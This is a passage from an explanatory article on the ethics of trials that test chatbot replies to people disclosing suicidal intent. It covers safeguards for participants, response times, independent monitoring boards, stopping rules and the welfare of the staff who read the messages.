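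About 86% of the panel opposed requiring participants to promise to call a hotline or stay in treatment. Such promises are hard to enforce and may protect the institution more than the participant. About 90% also opposed excluding people at high risk. A trial that admitted only people with mild suicidal thoughts would be easier to run, but it would provide little evidence about how to help Dana.

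### What researchers owe someone who discloses intent

Researchers who ask about suicidal intent must decide beforehand what they will do with the answer. Of the 23 studies in *Don't Miss the Moment*, only eight reported any safety measures. Some sent an automatic message with sources of help. In one study of adolescents, staff checked the answers twice a day and contacted 32% of the participants at least once over four weeks. In another study, an on-call clinician received an email when a participant reported an attempt or severe suicidal thoughts with intent or a plan, which happened in less than 1% of answers.

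Nock's panel strongly favored direct contact from the research team when someone was at high risk. But half the panel members chose 12 hours as the longest acceptable delay after an answer that suggested imminent danger, and only about a fifth chose six. A 12-hour delay may be realistic for a small university team with no overnight staff, but it is far too slow for someone who has only minutes. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* describes a faster system in China. A high-risk answer immediately alerted the researchers, who tried to reach the participant within 15 minutes and called the parents if they got no reply. Each participant had also written a safety plan at the start.

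*SIMON*, a plan for another phone-survey study, rules out responding to individual answers in real time. It gives participants details of crisis services and explains that experts don't agree on how to identify acute risk, and that answers might arrive late because phones upload them only over Wi-Fi. A chatbot study couldn't use the second reason, since the company receives each message immediately. The first reason still applies, but it supports offering help to everyone who discloses intent, not withholding it until researchers can measure risk precisely.

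Every participant in a trial of crisis replies should see a crisis line's number from the start and be able to reach a trained member of the study team at any hour. If someone says they have already hurt themselves, the team's only task is to get them medical help. The panel split evenly on whether to ask the police for a welfare check on a participant at high risk, partly because such visits can end in violence. Researchers should state in the consent form when, if ever, they would request one.

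Good safeguards also change what a trial measures. If a trained person phones everyone in both groups after five minutes, the difference in outcomes between the two replies may shrink. The researchers would have to accept that, because leaving people without help to get a clearer result would be indefensible. But they should report how often staff stepped in, since a company using the same reply without that support couldn't expect the same outcomes.

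### Independent monitoring and stopping rules

Researchers should expect some participants to attempt suicide. In three studies of adolescents who had recently left the hospital, between 6% and 9% made an attempt within 28 days. Among 237 adults with current suicidal thoughts, 3% did so within two weeks. None of the studies in *Don't Miss the Moment* reported a death by suicide. These people were already at high risk, so the attempts don't show that the surveys did harm. But a research team has to be able to tell expected events from signs that something is wrong.

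An independent monitoring board can compare the groups while the trial is running. Nock's panel disagreed about whether studies that only observe people need such a board. The case for having one is much stronger when a trial gives people different replies, particularly if the company running it wants one of the replies to perform best. At least one member should have experience managing suicide risk, and the board should be able to stop the trial without the company's permission.

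The rules for stopping the trial should be set before anyone joins. For example, a board might pause the trial if at least 10 of the first 12 attempts occurred in the same group. If the two replies were equally safe and the groups were the same size, that would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But at a 1% attempt rate, a trial of 1,130 people would have about 11 attempts in total, so a board that waited for 12 might act too late. The board should also watch for earlier signs of harm, such as rising suicidal intent after ten minutes, and review every death and dangerous reply as it happens.

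A board should need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. If a trial stops early because a chatbot's reply seems to help, the result can exaggerate the benefit, whereas stopping for apparent harm may only delay the research. *Characterizing proximal risk for depressive symptoms and suicidal ideation*, a registered phone-survey study of adolescents who use cannabis, has a similar safeguard for individual participants. Its researchers will record any significant rise in suicidal thoughts as an adverse event and follow it until it resolves.

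The people who read the messages need protection too. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* (Kiekens, Robinson and colleagues, 2021) lists researchers' training and well-being among the responsibilities of anyone who monitors self-injury in real time. A trial with staff on call all night would need enough staff for everyone to take breaks, and someone for them to talk to if a participant dies.
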